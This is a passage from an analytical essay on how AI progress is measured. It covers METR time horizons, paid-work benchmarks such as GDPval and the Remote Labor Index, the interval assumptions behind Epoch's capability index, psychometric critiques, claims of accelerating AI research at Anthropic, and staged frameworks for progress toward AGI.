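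Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives rough estimates of the horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 percent estimates are much less certain because they extend the curve well below the two-hour tasks. Still, the same data can suggest rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

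In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data that benchmark-based horizons are far too long. He estimates that the real horizon for 80 percent success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

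Part of that gap may come from differences in whose working time is being estimated. Naam mentions that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take METR's programmers 160 minutes, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range, and the benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is extrapolated from index scores, so it could also be wrong. His evidence is a strong reason not to apply METR's hours directly to a company's work, but a weaker reason to think METR has mismeasured its own tasks.

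### Sampling paid work

A benchmark maker can ask whether anyone pays for a task instead of how long it takes. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, starts with nine sectors that contribute heavily to US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, which gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and film editors.

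Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task might include several files and require a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons on the public tasks.

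The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, uses projects that clients have already bought. The 240 projects, which Epoch AI says come from freelancing platforms, include product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal. At release, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects.

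Both launch scores come from models that are now old, so they don't show what AI can do today, but the contrast between them is still useful. In the same autumn, one test of paid work made AI look close to professional level, and the other, the Remote Labor Index, made it look nearly useless. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were often longer and involved more visual design and unusual file formats. "Economically valuable work" was too imprecise a target to determine which result should count.

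Newer tests show the same problem on a smaller scale. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* compared models in September 2026:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business processes) | 41.4 | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 73.5 | 64.4 | 81.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional computer work) | 59.3 | 56.4 | No score |

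Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra a slightly lower OSWorld score, 72.6 percent. On Journal du Net's figures, Opus 5.5 has a higher weighted average than Astra on the first two tests unless AutomationBench gets more than about 86 percent of the weight. All of these tasks resemble paid office work, but a buyer still needs to know which kind matters more.

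### What the samples leave out

GDPval covers more kinds of work than a programming test, but it excludes most physical work and occupations in smaller sectors. Each task comes with instructions and the relevant files, whereas at work someone may first have to discover that a client's request makes no sense or that an important file is missing. A blind comparison can identify the better report, but an employer also needs to know how bad the failures are, since an AI could win 99 percent of comparisons by writing 99 slightly better reports and one that ruins the company.

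Freelance projects are more complete, and the price is evidence that somebody wanted the result. But freelancers mostly get work that a client can separate from the rest of the business and hand to an outsider. The index also leaves out projects that need continuing discussion with a client, which are a large part of what many freelancers do.

Neither test automatically weights its tasks by their economic value. OpenAI used wages to choose GDPval's occupations but wrote the same number of tasks for each. A plain average therefore gives each occupation about 2.3 percent of the weight, even if one has ten times the total wages of another. Counting freelance projects equally has a similar effect. If an agent completes nine projects worth $100 each and fails one worth $9,100, it has completed 90 percent of the projects but only 9 percent of the work by price.

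### When should wages set the weights?

Weighting scores by wages would give a definite ranking of systems A and B from the first section. A scores 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, while B scores 50 and 60. If employers spent 10 percent of the relevant wages on mathematics and 90 percent on long tasks, A would score 26 overall and B would score 59.

That comparison is sensible for estimating how much current labour spending AI could affect. Weighting by hours would be better for estimating how much working time it could free up, because a cleaner's hour would count as much as a lawyer's. In either case, the purpose determines the weights, and other people can check them against labour statistics. A test average still wouldn't show how much work employers would hand over to AI, since that also depends on its reliability and the cost of checking the results.

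Neither set of weights is a good general measure of importance. Wages depend on how many people can do a job, where they live, and how much others need the work. Unpaid care gets no weight if we count wages, though it would get plenty if we counted all hours of useful work. The weights can also be poor guides to danger. Business Standard reports OpenAI's claim that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's browser software during testing. Security researchers earn a tiny share of all wages, but the ability to find and use such flaws may matter a great deal to someone assessing the risk of an attack.

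Weights based on prices also change when AI succeeds. Suppose an economy spends $100 on each of two kinds of work, and a model can do all of the first and 20 percent of the second. It scores 60 percent. If competition then cuts spending on the first kind to $10, the same model scores about 27 percent, because the work it can do has become cheap. Keeping the old prices would prevent this fall, but after enough years they would no longer reflect the economy. Statisticians face the same choice between old and current prices when they measure growth in the output of ordinary goods.

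### Money as the least bad measure

Gregory Lewis argued in 2026 that economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress. Doubled unemployment obviously matters, but it is hard to say whether a capability index reaching 300 does. The price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. Lewis also points out that most stories in which AI transforms the world involve drastic changes to the economy, so an economy that hardly changes is evidence that the transformation hasn't happened.

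He raises substantial objections to his own proposal. A high price doesn't show how much more capable a model is, and subsidies or investors' hopes can inflate spending. AI companies' revenue can grow very quickly while any effect on employment remains hard to see. Adoption may also lag behind ability, because firms need time to build products and change how people work. Money therefore measures AI's economic effects well, but it is only indirect evidence of what AI systems can do.

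OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These are large shares, but the researchers didn't actually have to give anything up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that increased research activity at OpenAI doesn't by itself show that science is moving faster.

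METR has also tried to measure value for money directly. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget above which people become cheaper than AI for an equal improvement. In a contest to train a small language model faster, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1 percent gain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out, but METR says the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. Most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed.

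### Longer horizons and faster work

METR's studies of software developers show that a fivefold increase in time horizon needn't bring anything like a fivefold increase in output. In its randomised trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Lewis notes that METR's later estimates reach a speed-up of around 20 percent, with many caveats, after horizons had grown from about one hour to five. Working on familiar code with high standards is a hard case for AI, and the developers may also have used it to make their work more pleasant instead of faster.

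A newer METR study found a larger effect at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The finding surprised some experts. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that one researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

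The cause of the faster rise in scores is harder to establish than the rise itself. METR concluded that extra computing power didn't explain the speed-up, while Naam cites two economists who think spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the 80 percent figure, so outsiders can't check it.

The study also can't show independently that capability scores track economic value. Its main evidence that the pace of progress had doubled was a steeper rise in Anthropic's scores on tests, which cover tasks that are easy to measure. Improving twice as fast at those tasks may mean creating value twice as fast, but checking this would require a measure of value that doesn't come from the same tests.

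## When do equal steps on a scale mean equal progress?

METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before depends on how much improvement each point on a scale represents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the figure behind the finding. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People who accepted all the tests in that index and the weight of each one would agree on which of two models ranks higher. They could still disagree about whether progress had doubled, because ten points gained this year might be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points gained in 2024.

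### From the score to what we care about

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that judging progress from a score takes two inferences. The first is from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second is from that skill to what we care about, such as being good at mathematics.

Rankings stay fairly reliable when we infer a tested skill from a score, and then a broader ability from that skill. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is short and covers only part of the subject. But we can't conclude that she is 50 percent better unless the score tracks the tested skill almost exactly and that skill is nearly the same thing as mathematical ability.

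Both links are that tight in a few cases. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because short-distance speed is more or less what people mean by "fast". Football ability is a more typical case. Faster players tend to be better, but Zinedine Zidane's advantage over ordinary professionals was not proportional to his speed, even though running speed has a true zero and equal units.

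Ten extra points can also be worth different amounts in different uses of AI. An autopilot that makes the right decision 90 percent of the time is about as useless as one that is right half the time, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made scientific breakthroughs in 1 percent of its attempts might already transform science, and raising that rate further would matter less.

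### The curve that fixes the intervals

The S-shaped curve in the ECI's formula determines how much capability each rise in a benchmark score represents. The table compares that curve with a straight line, for a benchmark with a slope of 1. I scaled the line so that the first rise counts as one unit.

| Rise in score | Gain on the S-curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 73 percent | 1 | 1 |
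| 73 to 88 percent | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88 to 95 percent | 1 | 0.3 |

The scores give no reason to prefer either column. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch's researchers started by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard. They chose an S-curve because they expected the bends at each end to be smooth. Lewis points out that they also tried a straight line with sharp corners, and that the two versions fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation.

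Lewis considers the choice between these curves fairly minor. It changes the gaps between neighbouring models, but the long-term rise looks much the same. Even a plain ranking of the models correlates with their ECI scores at about 0.97.

He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could relabel each capability *C* as 2^*C*, which gives 2, 4 and 8, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every predicted score stays the same. The steps between models are equal on the original scale, but on the new one the second step is twice the first. If the benchmarks have different slopes, the redrawn curves for steep and shallow benchmarks have different shapes, so assuming a shared shape rules out the new scale. But real benchmarks follow an S-curve only roughly,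 some more closely than others.

Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and little evidence shows which method is right.

### Rasch and Mokken models

A Rasch model gets firmer intervals by requiring every question to have the same discrimination. The chance of a correct answer is

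P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))

where *C* is the test-taker's ability and *D* is the question's difficulty. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. If a model has an 80 percent chance on an easy question and a 20 percent chance on a hard one, a model one unit better has about 92 and 40 percent. "One unit better" therefore means the same thing for every question and at every level. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Ignoring draws, a lead of 100 points gives about a 64 percent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

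The ECI doesn't have this property, because its benchmarks have different slopes. With Epoch's slopes, a gain of ten index points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. An index maker could try to collect benchmarks with equal slopes and fit a Rasch model to them, but Lewis objects that the resulting intervals would only measure how well models answer the questions. Equal steps in the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly needn't be equal steps in mathematical ability. The same problem arises even in chess, where the aim is to win. The best programs never lose to people, so their ratio of wins to losses is infinite, but it would be odd to call them infinitely better players.

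A Mokken model assumes no particular shape for the curve relating ability to the chance of success on a question. As Michell explains in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), it requires only that each curve rises with ability and that the curves for different questions don't cross. It can put people and questions in order but can't measure the distances between them. Epoch's fitted curves for ARC-AGI and WeirdML violate the second requirement because they cross at an index score of about 145. ARC-AGI is harder for models below that score, and WeirdML is harder for models above it.

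The choice is therefore between a scale with exact intervals for how well models answer test questions and a ranking that may carry over to the ability we care about. Judgement can sometimes add a little information to the ranking. Lewis notes that most people would place the United States between Iceland and North Korea in how democratic they are, and would say it is further from North Korea than from Iceland. People can probably compare some gaps between AI models in the same way, if one gap is far larger than the other, but such comparisons aren't precise enough to show that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9.

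### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic doubt about tests for people, long before AI indices existed, in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He separated the scientific task of showing that an attribute such as intelligence comes in amounts from the instrumental task of building a procedure to estimate those amounts. An attribute could have an order, so that some people have more of it than others, without having amounts to estimate.

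Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argues that psychometricians, who study psychological testing, skipped the scientific task of checking whether the attributes they test are quantities, and then forgot that they had skipped it. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. A procedure can meet that definition even when there is no quantity to measure.

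In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that the charge was largely irrelevant to item response models. Researchers check whether these models fit the data, which might seem to test the assumption of quantity too. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answered that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. He also thinks a good fit proves little, because test makers usually discard questions that fit badly. With enough effort, he argues, they could build a test to fit any model.

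His objection also draws on a strange feature of these statistical models. Suppose test makers removed all randomness, so that every AI model with ability above a question's difficulty answered correctly and every one below it failed. We could see that one AI model passes the ten easiest questions and another only nine, but not how far apart their abilities are. The intervals come from the smooth rise in the chance of success, so a seemingly perfect test would lose them. Lewis suggests one possible defence is that a success rate carries more information than a pass or fail. This defence works only if success is partly random because of how ability itself operates, not because of errors in the test.

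Michell seems right that a good fit doesn't prove a scale's intervals are real. In Epoch's case, two curves with different intervals fitted about equally well, so the fit can't show which intervals are real.

Michell would not criticize researchers who openly treated it as a provisional assumption that the attribute they measure is quantitative. Epoch's researchers partly do this in the Rosetta Stone paper, where they admit that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

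### Is ten points always ten points?

Epoch AI makes the stronger claim in its guide to the index that the scale is linear, so ten-point gains from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150 should in theory be "equally 'impressive'". It adds that relative changes in the slope of a trend indicate faster or slower progress.

Equal steps on Epoch's scale are equal in the sense that, under its formula, a ten-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But the same factor can produce very different changes in score. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts that a model's score would rise from about 0.01 to 0.06 percent as it goes from 100 to 110 on the scale, and from 26 to 74 percent as it goes from 140 to 150. The first gain would be visible only on easier tests, so calling the two gains equal depends on how the formula links easy and hard tests.

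If "impressive" means how much people notice an improvement, the index has not always matched it. Epoch's researchers found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. They suggested that several notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less striking, and that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if the intervals come from the assumed curve, there was no strong reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

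Epoch also warns that other things we care about may not change linearly with ECI points. When it launched the index, for instance, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Minutes or doublings

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal units, but equal gains in minutes may not represent equal progress. By Lewis's figures, the 50 percent time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

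| How we count | Up to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, starting from zero | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings, starting from one minute | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Measured in minutes of task length, Opus 4.6 gained more than all earlier AI research combined, though it was somewhat above the trend and estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain. At 80 percent success, it added only about 40 percent to the previous total, or half a doubling. Steady exponential growth always produces results like these, because each doubling adds as much as all previous progress combined. In minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with about twice on the index.

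The two measures look different mainly because people plot them differently. METR's formula is the same S-curve as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. In the Rosetta Stone paper, a straight-line fit between the index and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85 percent of the variation. The same models can therefore show steady gains on the index while their time horizons, measured in minutes, grow exponentially.

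Lewis suggests that time horizons may be rising exponentially because of how long people take on harder tasks, not because of how AI is improving. He could recall the times tables much faster than a child who has to work them out, but he might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a mathematics PhD exam. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, a model that improves steadily in the difficulty of tasks it can do will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Studies of how long people take on tests support this, since differences in ability tend to multiply or divide completion times by some factor. METR's results also fit, since each additional 6 percent of its tasks that a model solves corresponds to roughly one doubling of the model's time horizon.

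Minutes are still the better unit for estimating how much clean software work an agent can do before a person has to check it, since 426 more minutes is a real amount of human work. Doublings are better for judging whether a trend has changed. If the horizon doubles every six months, the gain in minutes keeps growing, so AI progress measured in minutes would always seem to be accelerating even though the doubling time is constant. Neither unit shows how much more capable Opus 4.6 is, because the scores give no reason to think that capability rises in proportion to minutes or to doublings.

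### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's results, uses the index as a "sanity check" on the horizon's faster growth.

Epoch AI had already found that its method reported acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated histories that had none. In April 2026, it ran a more thorough test, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. The index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, described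 these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The results held when Epoch adjusted for how often companies released models. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

Lewis offers another explanation. Around the time reasoning models arrived, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. If those tests shifted the index toward reasoning, it would have risen faster even if models were improving at the same overall rate. As evidence, he found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when he removed a feature of Epoch's method that pulls all slopes toward zero.

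He sees the same pattern in METR's tasks. Growth sped up when models passed a score of about 25 percent, which is roughly where METR's single-step software tasks end and its longer ones begin. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because small improvements compound over many steps. For example, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90 to 95 percent raises its success rate on a ten-step task from about 35 to 60 percent.

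If we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its 50 percent time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length. This odd result supports the idea that METR's two kinds of task don't fit one curve. If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon aren't independent evidence of an acceleration, since both switched to reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models arrived.

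But steeper slopes don't by themselves create a false acceleration, because Epoch's model estimates each benchmark's slope and adjusts for it. Lewis accepts this and calls his analysis far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may also look flatter only because most of the models tested are too good for them. Lewis did not refit the index on only older or only newer benchmarks, partly because a real acceleration might disappear in such sparse data.

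WeirdML doesn't settle the dispute either. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so he would expect no acceleration there. Epoch suggests instead that WeirdML tests something developers haven't trained for, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change is hard to detect.

Neither Epoch nor METR appears to have published a reply to Lewis. Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of the Rosetta Stone researchers, commented on a draft, but Lewis says that this doesn't imply agreement. There is good evidence that scores on mathematics and programming tests began to rise faster in 2024. The evidence is much weaker for a speedup in general capability, which also includes work whose results are harder to check.

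### The claim about Anthropic

METR's recent figure for Anthropic has similar limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also underestimate future acceleration if AI automates more research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would explain why the two differ.

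The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 depends on treating equal steps on the scale as equal progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. If that means 20 index points in each period, and five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours after the first two years and 256 hours after the third. The last year's gain in hours would be 16 times that of the previous two years, despite the equal gain in index points.

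Some claims about speed only require a scale to rank models correctly. If one company took 18 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took nine, the second made the same progress in half the time, whatever numbers we give the levels in between. But METR's claim compares two different stretches of the scale, one that Anthropic's models covered before October 2025 and a higher one that they covered afterwards. METR can say they moved twice as fast afterwards only if it assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress on both stretches.

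### The precedent of temperature

The makers of early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol both expand as they warm, but not in quite the same way. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at two fixed points and have evenly spaced marks between them, they will still disagree slightly in the middle. To find out which liquid expands evenly, the makers would already have needed a reliable way to measure temperature.

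Scientists eventually got out of this circle by gradually using theory and instruments to correct each other. Lewis cites *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, for this history. Scientists found regularities with rough instruments, developed better theories from those regularities, and used the theories to build better instruments. Thermodynamics finally gave temperature a definition that didn't depend on how any particular liquid expands.

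Even so, the choice of unit can depend on the purpose. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that someone might reasonably treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvins as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Cooling something by one degree is also far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in looking for such a theory. They can reset a model, test it thousands of times without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes. A model's error in predicting text also falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train it. But halving that error doesn't make a model twice as capable, just as halving someone's reaction time doesn't make them twice as intelligent.

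Lewis thinks measuring AI progress differs from measuring temperature in several ways. People broadly agree about what feels hotter, but they disagree sharply about how fast AI is improving. The scales of mercury and alcohol thermometers differ only slightly, whereas one popular measure of AI rises linearly and another rises exponentially. AI also has few fixed reference points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

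The lack of fixed points may be the hardest of these to overcome. Water boils the same way whatever thermometer is in it, so thermometer makers could repeatedly check their instruments against it. Benchmark makers choose tests partly to separate the latest models, so the tests change as the models do. Epoch sets its scale using two models, but that can't establish whether a model that scores midway between them is also midway in capability.

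## Could a benchmark measure a path to general AI?

Milestones don't require a scale with equal intervals, because a system has either reached a milestone or it hasn't. Vaintrob suggests that people who want to measure progress toward AGI should spell out the steps they expect between present systems and AGI, even if only as a few rough stages. She argues that without some idea of those steps, a benchmark maker ends up tracking something fairly random.

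### Position on a bent path

A dimension gives each ability a fixed weight, but which ability matters can change from stage to stage along a path. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck in Anthropic's software development. (Anthropic's own figure for the share of code is over 80 percent.) When people wrote most of the code, an AI that wrote it faster was clear progress toward automated development. Now an AI that could check code reliably would help more, but an index with fixed weights would still reward faster writing as much as before.

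Measuring position also requires a rule for systems that are off the path. In the first section's example, the mathematics score rises from 50 to 80, and then the long-task score rises from 20 to 80. If each stage counts as half the path, system A, with 80 in mathematics and 20 on long tasks, is halfway along. System B, with 50 in mathematics and 60 on long tasks, is off the path. If a system gets no credit for the second stage until it finishes the first, B is still at the start. If B is moved to the nearest point on the path, which is 80 in mathematics and 60 on long tasks, it is about 83 percent of the way along and ahead of A.

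The strict rule can also make steady progress look sudden. If B's mathematics score then rose to 80, B would jump from 0 to 83 percent, although most of that gain would reflect skill it already had on long tasks.

### Four stated paths

Several groups have drawn up stages like these. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's version, which they compare to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed ordering systems by how much time their human competitors get. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will automate AI research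 in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Path | Stages | End point | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional, Superhuman | Outperforming all humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Each level has a higher pass mark |
| OpenAI's levels | Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators, Organizations | Doing the work of an organisation | None given with the definitions |
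| Ngo's t-AGI | One second, minute, hour, day, month, year | Beating most experts at basically everything | Staying coherent for longer is harder |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coding, automated research, superintelligence | Being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Each stage speeds up work on the next |

The order of DeepMind's levels is true by definition. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, so every Expert system is also Competent. Because the order follows from the definitions, it doesn't predict which abilities will come first. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which abilities arrive can matter a great deal for safety, since a system that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

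Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100 percent. A system that reaches the median on 85 percent of tasks and the 90th percentile on 60 percent would be only Emerging if the required share were 90 percent, Competent if it were 80 percent, and Expert if it were 55 percent. They propose no benchmark, and say that any future one would need a way to keep adding tasks.

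The framework also has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead. Five levels describe systems better, but someone would then have to decide whether a broad, mediocre system is further along than a narrower, excellent one.

OpenAI's levels come closer to describing a path that changes direction, because they move from conversation to problem solving, then to action and invention. At the 2024 meeting, OpenAI's leaders said their systems were at the first level and close to the second. However, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) suggests that "human-level problem solving" may be no easier to specify than AGI. Systems also may not reach the levels in order. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, helps scientists make discoveries,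 which sounds like level four, but it can't hold a conversation, which is level one. Restricting the scale to general-purpose systems would exclude AlphaFold, but OpenAI would still need to say how good an agent has to be.

Exact thresholds would help evaluators agree on whether a system has reached a milestone, but they don't justify putting the milestones in a particular order. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each of its levels. For example, to count as "self-improving AI", a system must keep improving on at least one kind of task for seven days in a row. Two evaluators could probably agree on whether a system had done this and still disagree about whether this milestone comes before or after another.

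### Ordering by time

Ngo does argue for his order. He calls a system a t-AGI if, at most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t*, with no time limit for the AI. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short texts and do simple jobs on a computer. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and review scientific papers, and a one-month AGI would have to found a startup or make new discoveries.

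He thinks a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty because even people struggle to stay coherent over long periods. Longer tasks also differ more from models' training data. And developers need more computing power and time to train models on them, so they can collect less data.

METR's time horizon is similar, but it is measured mostly on software tasks, while a t-AGI has to succeed across most cognitive work. This breadth makes the order harder to maintain, since horizons differ widely between fields. An expert with one second to think can also draw on decades of practice. A commenter on Ngo's post points out that a chess grandmaster could easily beat GPT-4 while spending one second on each position.

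The same commenter objected that tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the design work was beyond language models. Ngo replied that an expert's month-long summary would explore many connected ideas, so AI would be able to produce a passable summary long before it could beat the expert's. He accepted that AI won't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, and predicted only that it will do so over a shorter period than we would otherwise expect. This claim is weaker, but researchers can test it by checking how much a task's length helps predict when AI first does it.

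### Do systems pass the milestones in order?

If milestones lie on a single path, every system that passes a later one should also pass all the earlier ones. Such milestones form a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, an idea Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s to analyse survey answers. Here are three hypothetical systems and four milestones on a possible route to automated AI research, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

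| System | Reproduces published results | Replaces human programmers | Chooses experiments as well as experts | Runs whole projects alone | Fits the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

On a Guttman scale, the number of passes shows which milestones a system has passed, so three passes can only mean 1110. System R breaks this rule because it and Q each have two passes, but on different milestones. Reporting only the totals would treat Q and R as equally advanced without a reason.

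Only 5 of the 16 possible patterns fit the order: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. If each result were an independent coin toss, a system would still fit about 31 percent of the time, so one system that fits is weak evidence. Ten that all fit would be strong evidence if they were independent. But many AI models are versions of one another, and newer ones tend to be better at most things, so ten models that fit are weaker evidence than ten independent systems would be.

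Something like R may already exist. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. Yet the group's forecasters expected full automation of coding to be some way off, and their model predicts that it will come before the automation of research taste. One of them took the result as a sign that automated coding might also be closer than he had thought.

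The result may not break the order, since P-Zero used only tasks with answers that can be checked. Whether Opus 5 passed the milestones out of order also depends on how good a system's taste must be to pass. It did if matching an expert is enough, but it may not have if a system must beat the best researchers in the world.

Vaintrob noticed a similar problem in results for FrontierMath's tiers. In late 2025, one of Google's Gemini 3 models had done better than another on the three easier tiers but worse on the hardest. The first had solved roughly 60 percent of the problems in the easier tiers and 5 percent of those in the hardest, while the second had solved about 40 and 20 percent. These are her rough figures, and the gap on the hardest tier amounts to only seven or eight problems.

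| Pass mark, easier tiers | Pass mark, hardest tier | Model with 60 and 5 percent | Model with 40 and 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 | 11 |
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 10 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 10 | 01 |

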